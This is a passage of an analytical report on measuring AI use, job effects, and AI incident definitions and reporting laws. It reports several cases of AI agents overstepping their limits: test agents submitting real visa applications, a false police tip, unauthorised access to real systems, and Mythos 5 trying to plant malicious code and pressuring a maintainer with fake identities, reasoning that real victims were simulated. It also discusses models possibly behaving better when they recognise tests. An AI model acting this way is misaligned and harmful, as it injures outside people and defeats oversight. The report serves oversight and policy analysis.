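AI use has also grown under the new wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share reached 24.6% by early October. Willison calculated that use among businesses with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the six surveys up to that point.

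The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the survey now asks about the use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that the share of businesses answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first results. The share answering "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, and the share answering "yes" from 24.6% to 24.2%.

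The new name is a plausible cause of this, though nobody has established it, since a shop owner with a chatbot may well doubt that it counts as superintelligence. The direction of the trend now depends on how an analyst treats the uncertain answers. Use fell by 0.4 percentage points among all businesses but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% among those that answered yes or no. The Bureau could have measured the effect of the wording by sending the old question to half of that fortnight's 200,000 businesses and the new one to the rest. The episode shows that a government's control over its statistics office can damage evidence even when nobody is trying to influence the result.

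The headline figure depends on who answers and what counts as use, even when the question's wording stays the same. The table includes two figures from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, and one from *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues. The household figure comes from another Census survey, summarised in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The last figure is from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, as reported in 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026).

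| Who was counted | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses with employees, November 2025 to January 2026 | AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same businesses, weighted by number of employees | AI in any business function | 32% |
| Firms of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| US adults, June 2025 | Somebody in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% |
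| People in the EU, 2025 | They use AI in their work | About 15% |

The first two figures differ because large firms are more likely to use AI. An official writing guidance for businesses needs to know that most businesses reported no use. The 32% is more useful for studying the workforce, although it counts everyone employed at a firm that uses AI, including people who never use it themselves.

Eurostat's figure looks low partly because it is a share of all people aged 16 to 74, employed or not. National statistics offices ask comparable questions throughout the EU, so the results can be compared between countries. Bulgaria's figure, for example, was 8.4%. A developer can also compare countries, but only by how much people there use its own product.

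Official figures are often late. The Census household survey collected answers in June 2025 and published them in April 2026, by which time developers had released several generations of models. The business survey, which runs every two weeks, shows that governments can work much faster if they ask only a few questions.

Businesses can report only the AI they know about, just as banks can overlook a model in a supplier's software. A manager may not know that half the staff use a chatbot on their phones. Even before the name changed, nearly one business in ten said it didn't know whether it used AI. But businesses can also report their plans, which logs don't contain. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual rate was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

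### Does AI cost people their jobs?

The sources differ most on jobs, because the number of tasks that AI performs is weak evidence of how many people an employer needs. An accountant who hands a spreadsheet to Claude might lose her job, take on more clients or work fewer hours, and the log would be the same in each case.

Inferring a user's job from the task is also risky. In the June Economic Index, managers made up 23% of the people Anthropic surveyed, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other things, such as writing or coding. An analyst who looked only at the tasks would conclude that few managers used AI.

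Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users because logs couldn't show how people experience AI at work, and linked their answers to a sample of their sessions. Ten percent thought it likely or very likely that they would lose their job within a year, which is slightly below the usual American rate of job loss. Of these, 38% gave AI as a reason, or roughly 4% of all respondents. The people who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

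This optimism is weak evidence that delegation is good for workers, because enthusiasts may delegate more. Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, which hardly changed the result, but it could not rule this explanation out. The sample was also far from typical. Only 12% of participants were women, and about 30% of all participants worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees. Anthropic left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period, so someone who had lost a job and stopped using Claude would probably not appear.

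Surveys of employers give more direct evidence about employment. Yotzov and colleagues, several of whom work at central banks, found that nine in ten executives saw no effect of AI on employment at their own firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. Executives know more about their firms' hiring plans, so their forecast deserves more weight, but both forecasts are guesses about a technology that has repeatedly improved faster than people expected. The newspaper 24 Chasa reports that by October 2026 a larger version of the survey covered nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. It found that 78% of firms used AI, and executives still reported essentially no effect on employment.

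The wording of questions matters here too. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had been through its training programme. Of those who used AI, 6% had cut staff because of it, 5% had added positions and 84% reported no change, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found the same 6% for cuts, but 47% of the small businesses it surveyed said that AI was creating jobs, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). A business owner can agree that AI is creating jobs without having hired anyone, so the Goldman Sachs figures, which cover changes in the respondent's own workforce, are more useful. However, graduates of one bank's programme don't represent all small firms.

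Employers have to file layoff notices, but these have provided little evidence of AI's role in job losses. The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs, but not to say whether AI was a cause. In March 2025, New York State added a question about automation to its form. Months later, the press reported that no company had answered yes. Few companies want to announce that they have replaced people with software, and an honest employer may find the question hard to answer if it is also cutting costs or losing customers. In public statements to investors, however, executives can have an incentive to attribute cuts to AI, because that sounds better than blaming falling sales.

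Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill for the same reason. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-October 2026.

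The data on unfilled vacancies may be the most valuable information the bill would collect. Suppose that 10% of a company's 1,000 employees leave each year and the company replaces only half of them because AI can do the rest of the work. After a year it has 50 fewer jobs and has filed no layoff notice. Much of the harm would fall on young people looking for their first job, and the company's records would not show their loss. Reports under the bill would reveal the lost jobs if companies answered honestly, but they would still rely on companies' own explanations of why they didn't hire.

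Even that would miss some lost work. If a family has a chatbot write a will, a local lawyer loses a client, but no employer has dismissed anyone. In the Census household survey, 4.5% of respondents said they had used AI instead of hiring a person, which corresponds to about 12 million people.

### Traces of AI in government documents

Governments are large users of AI, and they don't always disclose what they use it for. American federal agencies have to publish inventories of their uses, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found the published inventories incomplete or inaccurate. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried measuring this use from outside by looking for AI-written text in public documents.

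The study covers 3,068 documents from ten official or government-related sources, six Chinese and four American. Documents from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, served as a baseline for those from 2024 to April 2026. A commercial detector, Pangram, split each document into sections and estimated what fraction of the text a language model had written.

In 2021, the fraction was close to zero everywhere. By 2026, it averaged 7% for the Chinese sources (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%) and 5% for the American ones (1% to 11%). The ranges overlap too much to show which government uses AI more. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant sign of AI writing. The highest figure, 13%, was for the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules for generative AI. In the American sample, the US Army journal *Military Review* had the highest figure, 10%. The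 White House science office showed no sign of AI writing, but this is weak evidence because only five of its documents dated from 2026.

The method is cheap, and journalists or academics can repeat it without anyone's permission. But detectors make mistakes, a careful writer can evade them, and Pangram has had little independent testing on Chinese text. Pangram also helped to pay for the study, which is a reason to repeat it with another detector. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose running the analysis every month on a fixed set of sources, and checking procurement records or interviewing officials if there is a sudden rise. The text analysis alone can't show whether an official used a model to tidy up a paragraph or to draft a rule, and it would miss a ministry that used AI only to analyse intelligence.

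## Evidence from incidents

Usage data rarely show who was harmed. Incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or behaves dangerously, leave more evidence of harm, but usually in two separate places. The developer or host has logs of the instructions the model received, its written reasoning and its actions. The victim, a regulator or the police see the result, often without knowing that an AI system was involved.

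On 18 July 2026, a website collecting information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia received a tip that a Claude model had invented during one of Anthropic's tests. The tip claimed that someone matching a description had been near the scene. A spam filter caught it before any detective read it. According to Southern (2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, and the police objected to the delay.

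For 72 days, Anthropic had a record of the event but did not know there was anything to look for. A detective who opened the message could have checked its claim, but could hardly have guessed that an AI test had produced it.

### What counts as an incident

In a harmful incident, somebody loses money, health or something else of value. In a near miss, luck or a safeguard prevents the harm, as happened with the false tip. Dangerous behaviour in testing, such as a model exceeding its permissions on a simulated network, endangers nobody as long as it stays inside the simulation.

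Lawmakers and agencies define incidents differently, so the same event can be reportable under one definition and not under another. In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance for companies that train and test AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight, even if nobody is harmed. A near miss is an event that came close to being a control incident. The false tip was therefore probably a control incident under this guidance, though most people would call it a near miss.

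"Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker made the agent do, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target.

California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, is much narrower. According to an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

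- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
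- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The European Union's AI Act also focuses on harm, but its threshold is lower. An event can be a "serious incident" if it causes a single death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The table applies the three definitions to five events. The answers are rough interpretations, and lawyers could dispute several.

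| Event | California | EU | US agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test agent submits visa applications on a real government website | No | No | Yes |
| A test agent tries to plant malicious code in a real software project, and a person stops it | No | No | Yes |
| A triage model rates a patient as not urgent, and the patient dies | No | Yes | No |
| An attacker hijacks an agent with hidden text and steals $1 million | No | Possibly | No |
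| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, which greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe | Yes | Not unless harm follows | Yes |

California could therefore receive no reports in a year full of troubling events. Lawmakers partly chose this when they limited certain categories to incidents that actually cause harm, one of the changes that the committee's analysis says were made to meet opponents' objections. A narrow definition tells companies when they have to report and spares officials from reading about trivial incidents. But it also leaves out harmless incidents that developers could learn from, which is a serious drawback for a technology this new. Nobody was injured in the visa and AISI cases below, yet developers learned a good deal from them about how agents go wrong. Near misses probably suit a voluntary scheme better than a legal duty, because it would be hard to fine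 a company for failing to report something that only might have happened.

Sources also count different things. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 test runs in its July case, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, lists the whole episode as one entry, *Incident 1633*. Anyone comparing totals from different lists first has to check what each list counts.

### The visa applications

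*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which an agent had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the agent found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in all. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

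HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts the 19 in August 2025, which would mean Anthropic disclosed them about 14 months after its agents sent them. The other accounts date the 19 applications to 2026.

The State Department had the applications on its system, but an incomplete form from a test agent probably looks much like one from a careless traveller. Anthropic could see in its transcripts that the sender was an agent. In July, it began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and it later widened the review to other tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review turned up most of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. PJ Media reports that the company contacted officials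 on 8 October, about five months after the first application.

The public needed information from both Anthropic and the State Department to understand what had happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described the submission of sensitive forms on real websites and explained how the mistake arose. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers could not tell from the report alone which agency had received the form. The State Department provided the number of visa applications.

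Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, but HuffPost reported that the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called them unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. Anthropic was right about the impact, but impact depends partly on luck. An agent that looks for the live version of a form could do real damage if the form authorised a payment.

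### Searching half a billion transcripts

A developer may miss an incident even when it has all the logs. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The search found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

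Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR. The missing set contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

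That is fairly reassuring about the most serious cases, but it would be more reassuring if a different company's model had done the second scan, because Claude might share the blind spots of the Claude models it was checking. The US agencies' guidance, published the following month, recommends cross-checking key facts with people and with models from outside the family that caused the incident.

The rise in disclosures during 2026 is poor evidence of how quickly incidents were increasing, because companies had also started looking for them. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, other developers soon identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed. One of Anthropic's four cases dated from January, so a count made in June would have missed it. In September, OpenAI reported six more incidents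 and released a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intend (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Agents probably did misbehave more as they became more capable and took on longer tasks.

### When the state tester has the logs

In AISI's case, it was the developer that lacked the records. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them 122 times. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

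From 25 July, some agents acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer could see that something was wrong with the proposal and refused the code, but had no way of knowing that it came from a British government test.

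AISI discovered the incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within an hour, then searched the transcripts. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, records unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Before publishing the report, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and GitHub helped it notify the users the agent had approached.

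Anthropic trained the model but did not run the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in its first response that it looked forward to working with AISI to learn more.

AISI was also investigating its own mistakes. It admitted that nobody had been watching the runs live, that it had been too slow to reassess the risks of internet access as models improved, and that errors in some prompts had made the agent believe it could only succeed by going beyond the task. It arranged for METR to review the incident independently. It also began searching past transcripts, and had scanned about 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

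The incident also deprived governments of some evidence about AI capabilities, because AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced only on 1 October that AISI could resume most of its work.

### Two analyses of one incident

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model had behaved this way. AISI would look better if the fault lay mainly with the model, and Anthropic if it lay mainly with the test.

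*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) and the technical report behind it, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), rely on simulated copies of the original test. The researchers gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it carry on or asked it whether carrying on would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

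The edits did not lower the rate of attack, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. When it carried on, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

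This weakens the logs as evidence. A log might show that the model concluded its victim was fictional, and a developer could sincerely offer that as the explanation. In AISI's experiments, the model reached this conclusion even when the facts available to it indicated otherwise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

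Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) works from the original transcripts. Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point and watched what several models did next. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The 83% doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack in general, because the replays started partway through a run that had already gone wrong. In the full set of runs, the model took unsanctioned actions 21% of the time. The comparison with the other models is more informative, since they all started from the same point.

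Both analyses found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, a finding made more credible by the fact that Anthropic had reason to want a different result. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the dispute is over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Newer models should also behave better in ordinary use if training explains the improvement, but they may not if awareness does. More replays of the same transcript are unlikely to settle this, because the models can recognise those as tests too. Records of how the newer models behave in real work would help more, and developers and deployers hold most of them.

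Anthropic also said that its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may have been true by October, but no one noticed the January 2026 case in the transcripts until August, so outsiders have some reason to want a demonstration.

### How quickly developers have to report

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, workshop slides that NIST presented in May 2026, distinguishes information sharing, which is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. The table compares the main rules for incident reporting.

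| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident at a large developer | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
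| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to a listed company's investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | Investors and the public |
| US agencies' guidance | A control incident or near miss | None, since reports are voluntary | NIST's AI centre and the NSA |

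The EU's law requires developers to report incidents without undue delay but sets no specific deadline. The voluntary code of practice sets a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

No US federal law places a general duty on developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. A Reuters explainer that CNA carried in September 2026 lists the laws that might apply in particular cases. Every state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers from consumers. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if it involved no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers. Anthropic filed for a stock market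 listing in October, and the securities rules will apply to it once it is listed. Those rules would probably still not require it to disclose a false tip to the police, because the tip makes little difference to the company's value.

California's deadlines run from the day a developer discovers an incident, so they do not limit how long an incident can go undiscovered. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it and 81 days after the event. That would have met the 15-day deadline if the tip had counted as a critical safety incident. Nearly 90% of the delay came before discovery, and a 72-hour deadline would have saved only six days.

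A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident also gives it a reason not to look very hard. If the deadline started at the event, the law would punish companies for incidents they could not reasonably have noticed. It is probably better to pair the deadline with some expectation about monitoring. The US agencies' guidance recommends monitoring AI agents in real time and keeping unalterable logs that let somebody reconstruct what an agent did. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to study how its advice on logging should change for AI.

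The guidance would also help combine the two halves of the evidence, since it asks developers to share timelines and transcripts with the victim's incident responders. Lawyers may discourage this. National Law Review advises companies to consider having lawyers direct their investigations, to keep the results out of court. A company can reasonably want that protection, but the victim may then get a much less detailed account.

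Unlike most of the other rules in the table, California's system lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the office that receives developers' reports. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. It keeps the reports confidential and must send the legislature an anonymised summary every year from January 2027. If the office compared the two sets of reports, it could learn how often developers leave out incidents that the public has reported.

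### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The visa case was its first public test. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report, the task force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". PJ Media pointed out that the statement included no penalty for companies that fail to disclose incidents.

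At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave Emil Michael, a senior defence official, the job of building a reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The members did not discuss new laws or rules. They have 120 days, until February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Two days after the meeting, Clayton said that a timely and comprehensive process for reporting incidents was a central priority, and MeriTalk reported that the task force was considering making reports mandatory.

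Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that the task force is not a regulator and that bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to telling regulators about them, and it sets no deadlines. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed the same month to set up a channel for their governments to report AI incidents to each other, but neither government can pass on what its own companies haven't disclosed.

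In November, the task force urged federal agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software company Emergent. Some protection makes sense, because a developer that expects a fine for every honest report will send fewer. Aviation regulators have long accepted a similar trade-off. The scope of the protection matters a lot, though. An agency could promise not to use the report itself against the company and still penalise the carelessness that caused the incident. If reporting also removed the company's liability for the harm, the government would get its information, but victims could not recover their losses from the company.

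As of early December, the White House does not appear to have launched the reporting system. Its latest talks with the companies set dates for other measures: the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee that will judge whether they keep to the accord is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*.

### Estimating the incidents that nobody reports

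Even a good reporting system will miss some incidents. Comparing two incomplete lists compiled by different people can give an idea of how many. This method is called capture-recapture, after biologists' practice of marking and releasing some fish, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that, in one year, developers report 40 incidents and regulators find 30 through inspections and complaints. Twelve incidents are on both lists. Developers therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents that regulators found, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, their 40 reports imply a total of 100. In general,

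estimated total = (developers' list × regulators' list) / number on both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so 42 are on neither.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
- Whoever compares the lists can tell when two entries describe the same event.
- An incident's presence on one list does not change its chance of being on the other.
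- All incidents have about the same chance of reaching a given list. (Strictly, it is enough if this holds for one of the two.)

The numbers are also small enough for chance to affect the estimate. Even if every assumption holds, a standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 129.

The last assumption is the least realistic for AI. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the developer will probably investigate and the regulator will certainly hear about it, but perhaps neither will find out if an agent sends a stranger a misleading email. The next table splits the same 40 and 30 reports by severity.

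| | Developers | Regulators | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 15 | 12 | 9 | 15 × 12 / 9 = 20 |
| Minor incidents | 25 | 18 | 3 | 25 × 18 / 3 = 150 |
| All, calculated together | 40 | 30 | 12 | 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 |

Estimating serious and minor incidents separately gives a total of 170, of which 112 are on neither list. Estimating them together gives a total of only 100. The combined estimate is too low because serious incidents tend to reach both lists. They account for nine of the 12 matches, which makes the lists seem more complete than they are. An analyst should therefore estimate the two groups separately. In this example, doing so also shows that the two lists together missed only 2 of the 20 serious incidents.

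Other departures from the assumptions can bias the estimate in either direction. If regulators learn of incidents from developers' reports, the overlap grows and the estimate is again too low. The estimate is too high if regulators look mainly at companies that report nothing, because the overlap shrinks.

Missed matches also make the estimate too high. If developers leave out the names of the organisations affected, as Anthropic did in October, an analyst might recognise only 8 of the 12 shared incidents, and the estimate would rise from 100 to 150. Developers could avoid this by giving the analyst the names confidentially. The analyst would also have to decide whether to count the visa applications as one incident or 20, and apply the same rule to both lists.

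This kind of calculation cannot count incidents that had no chance of reaching either list. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device, and adapt its strategy as it spread. No developer would have logs of such a worm, and its victims might never learn that an AI model was involved. Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting that covers more than the leading developers' models, which would at least give those victims somewhere to describe what they saw.

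## When a developer's evidence can be relied on

Most of what outsiders know about advanced models starts with a developer's own account, such as a system card or an incident report, and the developer usually gains if that account is reassuring. Economists have studied the same situation in ordinary markets, where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do, and their first conclusions were surprisingly optimistic.

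### What silence can reveal

Suppose three developers have models with risk levels of 1, 5 and 9, where 9 is the most dangerous. Each developer knows its own model's level and can either prove it or stay silent. Customers know the three levels but not which developer has which, so they assume that a silent developer's model has average risk.

1. If all three stay silent, each counts as a 5. The safest developer does better by proving that it is a 1, so it discloses.
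2. The two silent developers are now the 5 and the 9, and their average is 7. The middle developer would rather count as a 5, so it discloses too.
3. The only developer still silent must be the 9, and its silence tells customers as much as a disclosure would.

Economists use the term "unravelling" for the process by which buyers' scepticism pushes sellers to disclose what they know. Sanford Grossman set out the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). Paul Milgrom reached a similar result the same year in *Good News and Bad News*, in which a sceptical buyer assumes that anything a salesman leaves out is unfavourable. If AI worked like this, governments would hardly need disclosure laws.

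The argument depends on three conditions that often fail for AI. One is that developers can prove what they claim. If they can only announce a number, the riskiest developer will announce a 1, just as the safest does, and customers will go back to treating every developer as a 5. The safest developer loses most from this, so it has a reason to invite outside evaluators.

Customers can't count on every developer to disclose its risk level if proving it harms the developer. Suppose three developers have risk levels of 1, 5 and 9, and customers assume that any developer that stays silent has the average risk of the silent group. Proving a level gives away trade secrets worth as much to a developer as a three-point drop in its assumed risk. The safest developer still discloses, because its assumed risk falls four points, from 5 to 1. The average of the other two is 7, so the middle developer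 would gain only two points by proving that its level is 5. It stays silent, and customers can't tell it from the riskiest. Robert Verrecchia worked out the general case in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983).

Finally, everyone must know that the developer has the information. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that otherwise a firm can withhold bad news, because outsiders can't distinguish it from a firm with nothing to report. If there are six developers, two at each risk level (1, 5 and 9), and only one of each pair has been able to test its model, the tested developers at 1 and 5 disclose their results. The three untested developers and the tested 9 stay silent, and their average risk is (1 + 5 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 6. Customers therefore assume a risk level of 6 for the developer that knows its model is a 9.

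Medicine has a partial remedy for unpublished results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials that researchers did not register in advance, so there is a record of a registered trial even if its results never appear. A register of planned safety tests could do the same for AI.

A law that makes developers report any test results they have can discourage testing. Suppose a regulator blocks any model rated above 7 and treats an untested model as a 5. A developer can release its model untested, but if it runs the test, it has a one in three chance of having to report a 9 and losing the product. The law also makes a developer's claim to have no results more believable, because hiding results would be illegal.

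In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed how a duty to report test results can discourage testing. If testing is cheap and there is no such duty, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and disliked the result, so the seller tests and discloses. If it must report any results, the seller may prefer not to test. A duty to report results is therefore much safer when it comes with a duty to test.

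### What vendors write when governments ask

American local governments have tried voluntary disclosure on a fairly large scale. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, asks companies that sell AI to government to fill in a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the system's data, testing and intended use. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets, interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, and spent months observing the coalition from inside. Two of the researchers, both experts in evaluating AI, judged the answers, because earlier work had shown that procurement staff often can't assess technical claims.

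A study of the FactSheet found vendors' answers often lacked the detail about design, testing and oversight a government would need to make a decision. Public officials wanted to use the FactSheet for due diligence and risk assessment. Vendors often saw it as marketing or a low-risk obligation, and worried that a frank answer could help competitors, create legal risk or be misread.

Unravelling is unlikely under these conditions. A vendor must complete a FactSheet to join the coalition, but the coalition mainly checks that the form is complete, not that it is accurate. A vendor can therefore answer every question without disclosing much, and the buyer sees no blank answers that might raise suspicion. The coalition also keeps a public registry of FactSheets, which helps governments compare products but means that a vendor who admits a weakness to one city may also be revealing it to competitors.

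The study is small, and the vendors interviewed all had 200 employees or fewer, so it provides little direct evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI. Large developers have more staff to test their models and more outsiders reading what they publish, but they share the same fears about lawsuits and competitors.

Kuehnert and colleagues found that some officials and vendors used FactSheets to begin a conversation. The researchers recommend following up with discussion, tests or a third-party evaluation, and suggest different disclosures for different audiences. A city could, for example, ask for a short public answer and then see the error rates in confidence.

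### When one side holds the proof

Somebody harmed by an AI system can go to court, where a judge can order the other side to hand over evidence, but this often fails at the first step. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* describes a catch-22, which it calls the privatization of proof, in which companies control the evidence and can demand that claimants first show why they need access to a system, which claimants can't do without access.

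TrueAllele is a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample came from a particular person. Parties fought over access to its source code in 24 court proceedings, and the court declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. A California court reasoned in 2015 that the defendant could already learn how the program worked from patents and published articles.

A New Jersey court took the opposite view in 2021. It noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven validation studies offered as evidence of the program's reliability. The defence could also point to a similar program, FST. An earlier court order had let experts inspect FST's code, and they found that it left out some weakly informative genetic data. This choice could overstate the likelihood of guilt, and nobody could have spotted it from the published method.

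These 21 refusals show how a developer's own studies can become a reason to refuse an independent check of those studies, though the refusals don't show that TrueAllele gave wrong answers. The same could happen with AI models if courts or regulators treated a detailed system card as a substitute for access.

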